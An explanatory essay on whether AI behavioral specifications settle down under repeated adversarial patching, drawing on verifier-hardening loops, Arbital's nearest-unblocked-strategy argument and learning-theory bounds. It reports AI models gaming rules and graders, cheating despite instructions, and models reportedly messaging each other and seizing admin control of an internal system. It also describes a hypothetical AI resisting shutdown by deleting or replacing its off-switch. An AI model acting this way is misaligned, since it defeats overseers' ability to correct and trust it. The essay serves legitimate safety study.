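# Do Behavioral Specifications Converge or Diverge Under Repeated Adversarial Patching?

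## What it means to patch a specification, and what convergence would be

A behavioral specification is a set of written rules, principles or automated checks for how an AI system should behave. Some are long public documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models and uses in training them. Others are a paragraph of instructions that a business gives its customer-service chatbot. A specification can also be a program, called a verifier, that automatically checks whether an AI system has done a task.

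People who write specifications rarely get to stop revising them. Someone finds behavior that obeys the wording but defeats its purpose, the writers change the wording, and the search starts again. People can reasonably expect the holes to run out, because each repair removes one, or the repairs to multiply, because each new clause brings its own edge cases. Part of this disagreement is real, and part comes from people counting different things.

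### Text, enforcement and exploits

An exploit is behavior, or an input, that defeats the purpose of a set of rules while satisfying them as written or evading their enforcement. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a narrower definition for experiments, under which an action games the specification if a model's developers or users did not intend it but an evaluation function still scores it highly. In one test, a customer service model is instructed to send customers a link for rating its performance, and the experimenters measure how much more often it omits the link when the customer is hostile. The AI system finds the exploit in that test, but a user can also find one and use it against the system, as with a jailbreak, an input that makes a language model produce what its rules forbid.

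Anthropic describes a case of the first sort in its technical report on Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, the model worked for an airline whose policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. The model got around this by either cancelling the booking and making a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification", or upgrading the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then changing the flights. Its written reasoning showed sympathy for passengers in trouble, one of whom had lost a relative. It was marked down because the correct response under the grading rubric was to refuse. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any path to a modification, the model stopped using these workarounds.

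That rewording is a patch, meaning a change to a specification or its enforcement made to block a known exploit. A specification is distinct from its enforcement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It describes the behavior OpenAI wants and leaves out most of how OpenAI produces it. Enforcement is everything used to produce that behavior: training, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and ordinary code around the model.

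Code can enforce a limit that a model fails to keep. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* retells a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to grant discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour talking it up to 80% off, and it produced a coupon code, which the ordering system refused. (The customer then paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments, and the owner had to cancel the order by hand.) This is one unverified anecdote, but it shows how the ordering system could reject the coupon without a new sentence in the chatbot's instructions.

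Developers can also patch a single fault in both places. OpenAI found that its models had developed a strange affinity for goblins. It removed a reward signal that favored goblins from training and filtered out training data containing words for creatures. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it also added a written instruction for its coding tool, Codex.

A published text records only some of the patches. It may stay unchanged for a year while engineers rebuild the filters behind it every week. The text can also be ahead of the product. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of the present, and training may lag behind an update, so a hole closed in the text may still be open in the product.

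### The patch loop

The patch loop is the repeated cycle of attack, patch and renewed attack. Two recent projects automate it with AI models in every role, which makes the steps easy to see. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, repair verifiers that grade AI agents on computing tasks. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, extend the method. Put together, a round goes like this:

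1. **Attack.** A "hacker" model tries to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. **Diagnose.** A judge decides whether a success was a cheat, an honest solution or an unexplained reward. Honest solutions do not count as exploits.
3. **Patch.** A "fixer" model changes the verifier, or the setting in which it runs, to block the cheat.
4. **Check legitimate uses.** A "solver" model attempts the task honestly against the patched version. If it fails, the patch does not go in.
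5. **Attack again,** this time against the patched version.

People in a hurry leave out the fourth step, but without it a fixer can win by rejecting everything. Rejecting legitimate behavior because a rule is too broad is called over-blocking or, in chatbots, over-refusal. A weak check still lets some over-blocking through. In one set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues saved money by testing each patch against a single reference solution. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of compiling custom code along with the real exploits, and the test missed this because the reference solution never used that method. Zeng and colleagues require three checks: a reviewer looks for patches that change what counts as finishing the task, a replay confirms that known honest solutions still pass, and a solver with no hints tries the task from scratch.

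A patch causes a regression when it breaks something that worked or reopens an exploit that was closed, so over-blocking introduced by a patch is one form of regression. A patch can also close the exploit it targets but change little, because agents switch to a variant, which is a new exploit that reaches the same end by a slightly different route. One task in the audit by Zhong and colleagues asked agents to set up a virtual display that reports three screen resolutions. Agents faked the software packages, faked the running process, or replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. Checking that the reporting program is genuine would not detect the fake packages.

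Studies of the loop often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that get past the current rules. They also often use held-out attacks, which experimenters keep out of the loop and use only to test its result, because a patch written with an attack in view will naturally stop that attack.

### A discount rule under attack

Suppose the owner of an online shop gives its AI agent one rule: never give a discount above 20%. A customer orders goods with a list price of £100 and presents two codes, each worth 20%. Each discount obeys the rule, but together they reduce the price to 0.8 × 0.8 × £100 = £64, which is 36% off. The owner then adds a patch that allows only one discount per order.

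The next customer takes a single 20% discount, pays £80, and persuades the agent to add a £30 item free as a goodwill gesture. The owner forbids free items. A third customer pays £80, complains about the packaging, and gets a £40 refund while keeping the goods. The owner forbids refunds unless the customer returns the goods, and the specification has now grown from one rule to four.

Something similar happened in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, staff talked the agent into providing numerous discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. In the second phase, the company added another AI agent as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and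 store credits doubled. The company was also changing tools and prompts during those months, so this is not a clean test of a rule, and refunds that triple from a low base may still cost less than the discounts they replaced. Still, concessions shifted from discounts and giveaways to refunds and store credits, much as they shifted form in the invented shop.

The owner could instead have replaced all four rules with one general rule, a move called consolidation. The rule would be that the total value given away on an order, in any form, must not exceed 20%. Its effect depends on what counts as value given away. If the agent counts every refund, it will refuse to refund a customer who returns an unopened jacket. A better definition is *G = V − P*, where *V* is the list price of everything usable that the customer ends up with, including credits and services, and *P* is the money the shop ends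 up with. The rule is then *G* ≤ 0.2*V*. For the returned jacket, *V* and *P* are both zero, so the agent allows the refund.

| Request | Original rule plus three patches | General cap (*G* ≤ 0.2*V*) |
|---|---|---|
| Two 20% codes on £100 of goods | Block | Blocks (£36 given away, £20 allowed) |
| 20% off £100 of goods, plus a free £30 item | Block | Blocks (£50 given away, £26 allowed) |
| 20% off £100 of goods, then a £40 refund with the goods kept | Block | Blocks (£60 given away, £20 allowed) |
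| £40 store credit on a £100 order, for no reason | Allow, wrongly | Blocks (£40 given away, £28 allowed) |
| £40 store credit because a £100 order came a month late | Allow | Blocks, wrongly |
| Free £5 delivery on a £10 order | Allow | Blocks, wrongly |
| Free replacement for a mug that arrived broken | Block, wrongly | Allows |

The cap blocks the store credit, which nobody had tried when the owner wrote the specific patches. It also blocks fair compensation and a common sales offer. But breadth is not the only cause of over-blocking, because the specific patch banning free items also blocks the replacement mug.

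The two approaches also differ in how easy they are to check. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that clear rules make violations easier to identify and the model harder to manipulate, but that they often fail to anticipate every situation. Anyone can check "no free items" against a receipt, but to apply the cap the agent has to know whether the mug really was broken, and a customer can lie about that. A customer might also get around the cap by asking the agent to cut the list price itself, so that nothing is "given away". AI safety researchers call this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. The cap still allows such workarounds, though fewer than the four rules do, at least on this small set of requests.

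### Three senses of convergence

Convergence in exploits means new exploits become steadily rarer for the same effort. Convergence in length means the text stops growing. Convergence in content means edits stop changing what is allowed. If the old and new texts permit exactly the same orders, the edit has changed only the wording.

The phrase "for the same effort" matters because exploit counts also fall when testers try less. Anthropic noticed that its staff had begun to tire of pressing the shop agent for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks, and later that their testing had slowed overall. Monthly discount exploits would therefore have fallen even if the shop had become no safer. The company then gave the agent to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found creative ways to get free goods. Results from automated loops also depend on the attacker's effort. Zhong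 and colleagues stop work on a task when the hacker fails three times in a row, and they rightly claim only that the result is "robust against the current hacker". Choosing statistical indicators that account for effort is a separate problem.

Each kind of convergence can occur without the others. The shop's original rule could stay at one line for years while customers continue to exploit its refunds, because the owner has not noticed or has given up. In that case, length has converged but exploits have not. If the owner instead fixes the refunds in the checkout code, the exploits could stop while the text doubles because the shop has started selling wine and needs rules about age. If she moves the limit from 20% to 15% and then to 25% with the seasons, length stays constant but the content never settles. If she adds ten worked examples of orders that the rules already decide, the text grows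 but its content does not change. In the British chatbot case, the content needed no revision because the owner had never authorized discounts, but a persuasive customer still got the coupon code.

The number of exploits and the length of the text can also keep growing together. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score well under simulated regulations, some of them taken from real law. After each round, they wrote a patch for every successful loophole and added it to the rules. In five environments that they ran for 100 rounds, the best scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Many patches addressed the visible wording of a strategy but not its mechanism. The growth of the text in this experiment is not separate evidence from the growth in exploits, because the procedure adds one patch per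 loophole and never removes any. An editor who could merge or delete rules might have kept the text short against the same attacks.

### Growth without an attacker

Specifications also grow when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI names four recurring sources of updates to the Model Spec: public issues and feedback, problems that staff find internally, changes in policy, and new capabilities and products. Exploits could prompt updates through the first two, but policy changes and new capabilities or products can require updates without any adversary. OpenAI also says it expects the document to expand as its models and products do.

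OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* support this. In September 2025, the company added principles for agents that act in the world, following the release of ChatGPT Agent. In October, it extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania, and added a section on users' ties to other people. In December, it added a section for users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026, it added a section on capabilities and limits, and removed guidance that only older models had needed. These additions were for new products and for users who might come to harm, but a word count would not distinguish them from a patch against a jailbreak.

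Public incidents can also prompt patches that don't respond to an exploit. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. The airline refused to pay, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held it liable for what the chatbot had said, in a case that Hinojosa also discusses. The customer was honest and had followed the chatbot's instructions. A shop owner who reads about the ruling may well add a paragraph to their own chatbot's specification about quoting the refund policy.

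A change of method can also alter a specification's length. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced a constitution of standalone principles with one that explains the reasons behind them, because it thinks models generalize better from reasons. These explanations add length regardless of any attacks.

Anyone interpreting length data therefore has to determine what prompted each edit. The cause will not always be clear, because text added for ordinary reasons can create new exploits. Suppose the shop, now under its general cap, begins to sell gift cards, and the owner adds a paragraph about them. A customer buys a £100 card at 20% off, for £80, and spends it on goods with a list price of £125, also at 20% off. Each order complies with the cap, but the customer has paid £80 for £125 of goods, the same 36% discount that two stacked codes gave at the start. The owner will now write another rule, and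 could fairly log the cause as either an exploit or a new product.

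## Why a banned behavior tends to return in a nearby form

The shop's gift cards reopened a loophole that the owner's general cap had closed. AI safety researchers have a general argument for expecting this, even from carefully written rules. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays on AI alignment, presents the argument in full.

### From X to X′

Suppose a system scores every option it can find and picks the highest. Its programmers dislike the winner, X, so they add a penalty for anything that matches their description of X. The system then picks the best of the remaining options. The features that made X score well still earn points, and options similar to X tend to share them, so the new winner is often X′, which does much the same thing as X but doesn't match the description.

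Arbital's main example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it gets smarter, giving people heroin becomes an option. Suppose heroin scores 90, cocaine 88 and taking out the garbage 10. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin to −10, which leaves cocaine far ahead of the garbage. In the story, the programmers ban the known drugs, and the AI plans to invent a new one. They ban the forcible use of any psychoactive drug, so it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After they ban persuasion, it goes back to taking out the garbage. Later, when it has become too capable for anyone to edit, it finds that it can alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

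This kind of penalty does not change the underlying goal. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of training. In the model, undetected cheating is still rewarded when detected cheating is penalized, but not when the reward for cheating is withdrawn.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar case at OpenAI in 2026. For over two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system, at first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. The company noticed when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days, the models found a new way to send messages through the same system.

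But X′ does not have to be near X. If everything similar to X scores badly, the highest-scoring behavior may be quite different. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents with automatically checkable penalties, describes an "inaction trap", in which an agent trained only with penalties drifts into doing nothing useful, because doing nothing breaks no rule. The paper recommends also rewarding the compliant action, so that training steers the agent toward it.

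### Three preconditions

Arbital's argument has three preconditions, which became explicit partly through a disagreement in the comments. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that nobody was likely to build a system that maximizes something minus ad hoc penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed". He read the argument more as a case against that design than as a prediction. The reply suggested that the real dispute was whether advanced AI systems would maximize anything over a rich set of options, and said the conditions would be added to the article.

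One condition for a banned behavior to return in a nearby form is that the system searches for behaviors and selects them by their results. If a program does X only because a line of code tells it to, deleting that line stops X. But a search that found X because it leads to some goal can also find other behaviors that lead there. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outcomes, is such a search, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns that it can converge on unintended solutions that earn high reward. Models vary in how strongly they search for exploits. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to learn to cheat was harder than expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one coding problem to another. GPT-OSS models carried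 it over much more readily.

The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list the neighbors of X. For example, nobody can check every chemical that might replace heroin. In tic-tac-toe, however, a person can check that none of the other eight squares can replace the center, so a ban on playing in the center needs no second patch.

Finally, the system must lack a complete definition of what people value. Chess is far too rich for anyone to list the good moves, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so its programmers don't have to keep patching its idea of good play. (This assumes that the program searches well. Arbital imagines a primitive one that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. Forbid that, and it may throw the queen onto the left edge.)

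Human values have no definition as exact as the definition of checkmate. "Poisonous" is one short word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very irregular boundary. Arbital argues that such words make "do X, but not the weird bad versions of X" feel like a simple instruction. Only a system that already had the whole concept of a bad version could follow it without having the boundary spelled out. A handful of examples labeled "not this" will probably leave parts of that boundary unspecified.

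### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes the wider pattern. A problem is patch-resistant if most simple solutions would just regenerate it somewhere else. The term is a warning against naive fixes, and the article states that it does not mean a problem is unsolvable.

Some problems are hard to patch because the unwanted behavior, such as staying switched on, helps with almost any goal. In the article's example, programmers write a shutdown function and the AI deletes it. When they penalize deleting or disabling the function, the AI writes another one to turn itself back on after shutdown. When they penalize running after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate agent to continue its work while it is off. Other problems are hard to patch because what people want, such as happiness, is complicated.

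The article also gives an example from the history of AI. A ringing burglar alarm is evidence of a burglar, but not during an earthquake, which can also set it off. Researchers in formal logic tried to write rules for such inferences and ended up with what Arbital calls "an endless nightmare of special cases". Causal models later represented the burglar, the earthquake and the alarm together, with probabilities, and the exceptions followed from the model without separate rules. Arbital rightly presents this as a warning about patching, though the special cases did end once someone found a representation that suited the problem.

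### Two seasons of a wargame

The game Trillion Credit Squadron went through the patch loop in public in the early 1980s. Players designed a futuristic fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered with Eurisko, a program that simulated battles and drew design lessons from them. Lenat reports in *Nature of Heuristics III* (1983) that most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored with many small weapons, and it won the 1981 national tournament.

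Lenat acknowledges that these were loopholes in the rulebook and had little to do with naval warfare. A hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit still left enough crew to run the ship. Its fleet also included one tiny ship too agile for any normal enemy to hit. If the fleet was losing, that ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would in effect start again.

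The organizers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless, but Eurisko won again. Lenat writes that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. Under the new rules, for example, a fleet could benefit from sinking its own damaged ships, which would otherwise slow it down.

*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), written after the first season, supports part of this account. Its fifteen draft changes would, among other things, make every ship possible to hit, drop repairs from tournament play, and stop players from buying single weapons just to absorb damage. Lenat describes his winning fleet as having all three of the features these changes target. But Housman never mentions Eurisko. He attributes the single-weapon trick to designers in general, and some of his changes address ordinary problems, such as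 games that ran for 550 rounds without a result. The organizers were evidently patching the holes that Eurisko used, though perhaps not only because of Eurisko. Lenat is the only source for the claim that there were more loopholes than before, and he gives no count.

The case is better evidence that a banned behavior returns than that it returns in a nearby form. Most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armor, almost the reverse of the 1981 designs. The attacker's general knowledge carried over, such as a rule of thumb that the best designs are nearly but not quite extreme. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the second tournament, which would have been too little time in the first year. The attacker was also partly human. Lenat weeded out the program's poor ideas every morning and put the credit at 60% his, 40% Eurisko's.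 The contest ended without a final patch. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the organizers said they would discontinue the tournaments if Eurisko won in 1983, and Lenat stayed away.

### Learning what the patches have in common

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested a remedy in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner forbids each in turn. Armstrong would give the robot the whole list of patches and have it learn what they are meant to prevent, which is presumably breaking vases. More ambitiously, a system might infer from "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk" that it should not imprison small children.

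Armstrong was not sure that it would work. He asked whether any set of examples could be deep enough, and whether the system might learn to manipulate the human instead. One commenter was more hopeful, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. The reply was that the simple pattern can also be wrong. If people deliver reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" fits the data and is simpler than any description of what they want. Another commenter thought the problem artificial, because a child whose grandfather shouts about a white vase does not conclude that breaking the blue ones is allowed. Armstrong evidently also wrote a later comment saying that he no longer really agrees with the post, without specifying which part.

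In assistance games, a related proposal, the AI treats a correction as evidence of what a person wants. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a babysitting robot is about to take the children to the park when their mother barricades the door. A robot that is trying to find out what she wants takes this as a sign that she doesn't want them to go.

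The grandfather comparison is much more plausible for language models than for a robot with a list of colors, because they were trained on a lot of text about what people want and can usually explain what a rule is for. In Anthropic's airline test, a single rewording of the policy ended both of Claude's workarounds. That rewording was roughly the single broad instruction that Arbital doubted anyone could give.

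However, a model that knows a rule's purpose may still not act on it. In a 2025 test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, a model cheated in 80% of attempts at a task (results reprinted by Rogero). It still cheated in 80% of attempts when asked not to cheat, and in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. None of the four added instructions brought the rate below 70%. The models in that test are now old, but evidence from 2026 points the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught OpenAI's o3 that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader.

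Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest why a banned behavior tends to return in a nearby form. They took 32 real regulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and trained a model to score well under the remaining rules. The model was not told to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered an average of 61% of the ones the amendments had closed. The same model found 43% when it was not trained but was prompted repeatedly with a growing list of patches. Presumably it understood the regulations equally well in both cases, so the extra loopholes came from training that favored higher-scoring behavior.

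Language models therefore weaken the third precondition where the difficulty was conveying the concept, but much less where training rewards something other than that concept. A model may have learned what the rule is for, but training reinforced the behavior that scored well.

### Listing what is allowed

Arbital suggests letting the system act only within conservative categories of strategies that people have actively approved, rather than starting with every conceivable option and removing the bad ones. A new option is then forbidden by default. The shop's agent could not have sold a gift card at a discount until the owner had thought about gift cards and added them to the approved list.

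With a list of permitted actions, the agent also could not replace a broken mug until the owner had thought to include mugs, so the list may have to grow with every legitimate use instead of every exploit. Permitted actions can also combine badly, as the two 20% codes did. Eurisko's 1981 fleet met the requirement for fuel tenders with warships that waited behind the lines and swapped places with damaged ships from the front. Lenat notes that the rules explicitly permitted the swap. Players had used it only in desperation, and nobody had expected a fleet designed around it.

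*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a constraint guarantees only the quantity it controls. If a program may edit only a limited amount of a prompt, someone still has to test what the edited prompt does. Similarly, a list of approved actions controls which actions occur, but their combined effect needs a separate check.

### Wider options

If the happiness AI had a fixed, finite set of options, each ban would remove at least one that scored above taking out the garbage, and after enough bans taking out the garbage would permanently be the highest-scoring option. Learning theory gives tighter bounds on the number of patches in some settings. In Arbital's story, the bans work until the AI gets smarter and new options appear. A new tool or product can also add options, as the gift cards did. So where the three preconditions hold, exploits will probably recur whenever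 the set of options grows.

This argument doesn't show how often exploits recur. A wider space might contain one new exploit or a thousand, and someone has to find them. Rogero finds that more capable models' exploits have become more sophisticated, but that studies disagree about whether they are more frequent.

The argument also doesn't show whether repeated patching makes the text longer or shorter. People get around laws in the same way, and each new scheme can prompt another clause. In corporate inversions, for instance, US companies kept finding new ways to move their legal homes abroad. But an editor can also consolidate, as the programmers in Arbital's story did when they replaced their list of drugs with a single category. This shortened the text, even though the AI got around the category too.

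## When repeated patching must end, according to learning theory

When the set of options stays fixed, a patcher eventually runs out of things to ban, but banning them one by one could take a very long time. Learning theory, the mathematical study of inferring rules from examples, gives conditions under which a few corrections are enough and conditions under which no number of corrections is enough.

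If the owner of a specification would give a definite verdict on any single case, the right rule is the one that matches all of those verdicts. The owner can't write this rule down in advance, so the system runs on a current rule instead. Exploits are cases the current rule wrongly allows, and false alarms are cases it wrongly blocks. Learning theorists call both counterexamples, and a patcher can learn from either.

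### Learning from counterexamples

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes an exchange in which a learner proposes a rule and a teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample. In one illustration, the learner has to work out when one poker hand beats another. Suppose it guesses that a hand wins if it holds two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can reply with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which loses although the rule counts it as a win, or with a queen-high hand against a jack-high hand, which wins although the rule leaves it out.

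Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, counts mistakes instead of proposals. Cases arrive one at a time, in an order an adversary may choose, and the learner judges each one before seeing the right answer. The two counts are almost the same. A method that never makes more than *M* mistakes needs at most *M* + 1 proposals, because every proposal except the last corresponds to a mistake. A limit on mistakes therefore also limits the number of patches.

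Programmers use a similar exchange, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, to generate code. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a synthesizer proposes a program and a verifier looks for an input on which it fails. That input goes on a list, and the next program has to handle everything on the list. Each counterexample eliminates at least one wrong program, so the loop must end if the number of programs is finite. But if each counterexample eliminates only one, the loop could take as many rounds as there are wrong programs.

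### The halving bound

A patcher can do much better by making each correction eliminate many candidates. Suppose the right rule is one of *N* candidates. The patcher keeps a list of the candidates that agree with every correction so far, and gives each new case the verdict that most of them would give. If that verdict is wrong, at least half of the candidates on the list were wrong too, and the patcher crosses them off. After *k* corrections, at most *N*/2^*k* candidates are left. The right rule is always one of them, so *N*/2^*k* is at least 1, and *k* is at most log₂ *N*.

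Suppose the shop's agent can give refunds of any whole number of pounds from £1 to £1,023. The owner finds refunds below some cut-off acceptable and everything from the cut-off upward too generous. She has never worked out where the cut-off is, but she can judge any refund she sees. It has 1,024 possible positions, from £1 (no refund is acceptable) to £1,024 (all of them are). Since log₂ 1,024 = 10, a patcher who follows the majority needs at most 10 corrections. If the right cut-off happens to be £200, the corrections might go like this:

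| Current rule | Correction from the owner | Cut-offs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Block refunds from £512 up | £511 was too much | 511 |
| Block from £256 up | £255 was too much | 255 |
| Block from £128 up | £128 was fine | 127 |
| Block from £192 up | £192 was fine | 63 |
| Block from £224 up | £223 was too much | 31 |
| Block from £208 up | £207 was too much | 15 |
| Block from £200 up | None | |

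These corrections are the least helpful possible because each one falls right next to the current cut-off. If the first exploit had been a £300 refund, only 300 cut-offs would have remained.

Another patcher might start by allowing everything and then block only the exact amounts the owner reports. With the same cut-off of £200, this patcher needs 824 patches, one for each amount from £200 to £1,023, and ends up with 824 rules that a single sentence could replace. If no refund is acceptable, it needs 1,023. Both patchers receive the same kind of feedback from the same owner, but only the first uses a report about £511 to infer something about £512.

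The bound assumes that the owner hears about false alarms as well as exploits. Two of the six corrections in the table came from customers whose refunds the agent had wrongly refused. If those customers had left without complaining, the rule would have stayed at £128. The owner would never have seen another exploit, and the agent would have kept refusing legitimate refunds of £128 to £199.

The bound also doesn't limit how long it takes to reach the last correction. Littlestone points out that an adversary can repeat a familiar case as often as it likes before presenting one that the learner gets wrong. A year without exploits therefore doesn't show that the last correction has been made.

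For written rules, the bound depends on length. Suppose the right rule fits in 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 64. There are 64^1,000 = 2^6,000 texts of that length, so 6,000 corrections are enough, provided that each text gives one clear verdict on every case. This number doesn't depend on how many cases exist. Nobody could keep a list of that many candidate texts, though, and Angluin notes that listing the surviving candidates is infeasible in most domains.

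### When the majority is not a usable rule

With cut-offs, the majority verdicts always form another cut-off. Other kinds of rule don't behave so well. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, apply Angluin's exchange to AI models that developers deploy, users flag and developers then update. Their example is a ranking. Suppose a specification has to rank safety, honesty and helpfulness, and three rankings are still possible:

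- safety, honesty, helpfulness
- honesty, helpfulness, safety
- helpfulness, safety, honesty

A majority ranks safety above honesty, honesty above helpfulness, and helpfulness above safety. No single ranking fits all three preferences, so the patcher cannot publish a coherent specification.

Requiring every interim rule to be a real candidate for the correct rule can greatly increase the number of corrections needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 coupon codes is fraudulent, and each version of the rule has to block exactly one code. An adversary can report 1,023 times that the blocked code was fine. A patcher who may start by blocking nothing needs only one correction, because the first fraud identifies the code.

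For the coupon codes, the halving bound of 10 is far too high, since one correction is enough. The exact figure is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner. It equals the depth of the deepest complete tree in which each fork is a case, each branch is a verdict, and each path from top to bottom agrees with some candidate rule. The dimension is 1 for the coupon codes. For the refunds it is 10, using a tree with £512 at the first fork and £256 and £768 at the next two, so no patcher can guarantee fewer than 10 corrections.

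*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) applies this to attacks on a classifier. The attacker knows the current classifier and alters inputs to fool it. After each successful attack, the defender sees the altered input and its correct label, and updates the classifier. If some candidate classifier would resist every attack, the total number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, whoever the attacker is. This process is essentially repeated patching, so the result limits how many patches are needed. The limit holds only while the defender keeps updating, so a classifier that one attacker has stopped fooling can still fail against a stronger attacker after release.

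### Cut-offs on a continuous scale

The refund example had a finite number of possible cut-offs because refunds came in whole pounds. Suppose instead that a filter gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1, and that the right rule blocks every score at or above some cut-off. An adversary submits a request that scores 0.5. If the patcher allows it, the adversary says it should have been blocked, which means the cut-off is 0.5 or lower, and submits 0.25 next. If the patcher blocks it, the adversary says it should have been allowed and submits 0.75 next. As *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) explains, the remaining interval always has another midpoint, so this can go on forever. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, even though a single number defines the right rule.

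Random cases are much easier to handle than adversarial ones. Suppose the patcher puts the cut-off between the highest score known to be fine and the lowest score known to be bad. The patcher can then misjudge the next case only if its score falls between those two. After *m* random cases, the chance of this is at most 2/(*m* + 1), because the new case would need to have either the highest fine score or the lowest bad score among all *m* + 1 cases. After 199 cases, the chance is at most 1%.

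*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes the same contrast with two measures of complexity. For these cut-offs, the VC dimension, which governs mistakes on random cases, is 1, while the Littlestone dimension, which governs mistakes in the worst case, is infinite. A test on random requests can therefore show that a specification is nearly right, but not that attacks will stop, because an attacker will look for the 1% of cases it still gets wrong.

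Between these extremes, Braverman and colleagues study counterexamples that depend only on where the current rule and the right rule disagree, without favoring either one, such as a random disagreement or the simplest one. With such counterexamples, the expected number of corrections is proportional to the Littlestone dimension for any finite set of candidates, even if every interim rule must come from that set. Ordinary users who flag whatever looks wrong may come close to meeting this condition, unlike an attacker who reports nothing and looks only for things the rule wrongly allows.

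A minimum gap between good and bad cases restores a finite bound on the number of corrections against any adversary. Suppose no case falls within a band of width *g* on the scale, with every good case below the band and every bad case above it. The patcher then only has to consider the cut-offs *g*, 2*g*, 3*g* and so on, because one of them must lie in the band. That leaves about 1/*g* candidates and at most log₂(1/*g*) corrections, so 9 are enough if *g* is a thousandth of the scale and 19 if it is a millionth. An owner can also create the gap by agreeing to accept either verdict on borderline cases, since nobody will then report them as errors.

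In an intermediate case, corrections must end but nobody can say in advance how many there will be. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) characterizes when this happens. One example is a cut-off for refunds made in whole pounds, with no maximum. The patcher can allow every refund until the first exploit. If that exploit is a refund of £1 million, a million cut-offs remain possible and at most 19 further corrections will follow, but the first exploit could have been any size.

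### Missing rules and wrong verdicts

All of these bounds assume that the right rule is one of the candidates. Suppose the owner would allow a £300 refund for a regular customer but not for a new one, while the rule can refer only to the amount. The owner will then sometimes approve £300 and sometimes reject it. No cut-off fits both verdicts, so the patcher crosses off every candidate. Adding a condition about the customer would solve this but lengthen the list of candidates. The guarantee from Montasser and colleagues likewise requires a perfectly robust candidate, and they leave open what happens to the number of successful attacks when there isn't one.

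Verdicts also have to be consistent. If the owner is tired and wrongly says that a £150 refund was too much, a patcher using the halving method permanently rules out £200. A more cautious patcher can wait for several reports to agree. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) does this for rules that allow or refuse an AI agent's actions. The system starts with no rules and learns from feedback on about half of the agent's actions. A language model proposes changes, and ordinary code rejects any change that would make two rules give opposite verdicts on the same action. A new rule then takes effect only when enough labeled cases support it. By default, this means at least 13 cases if none contradicts the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do.

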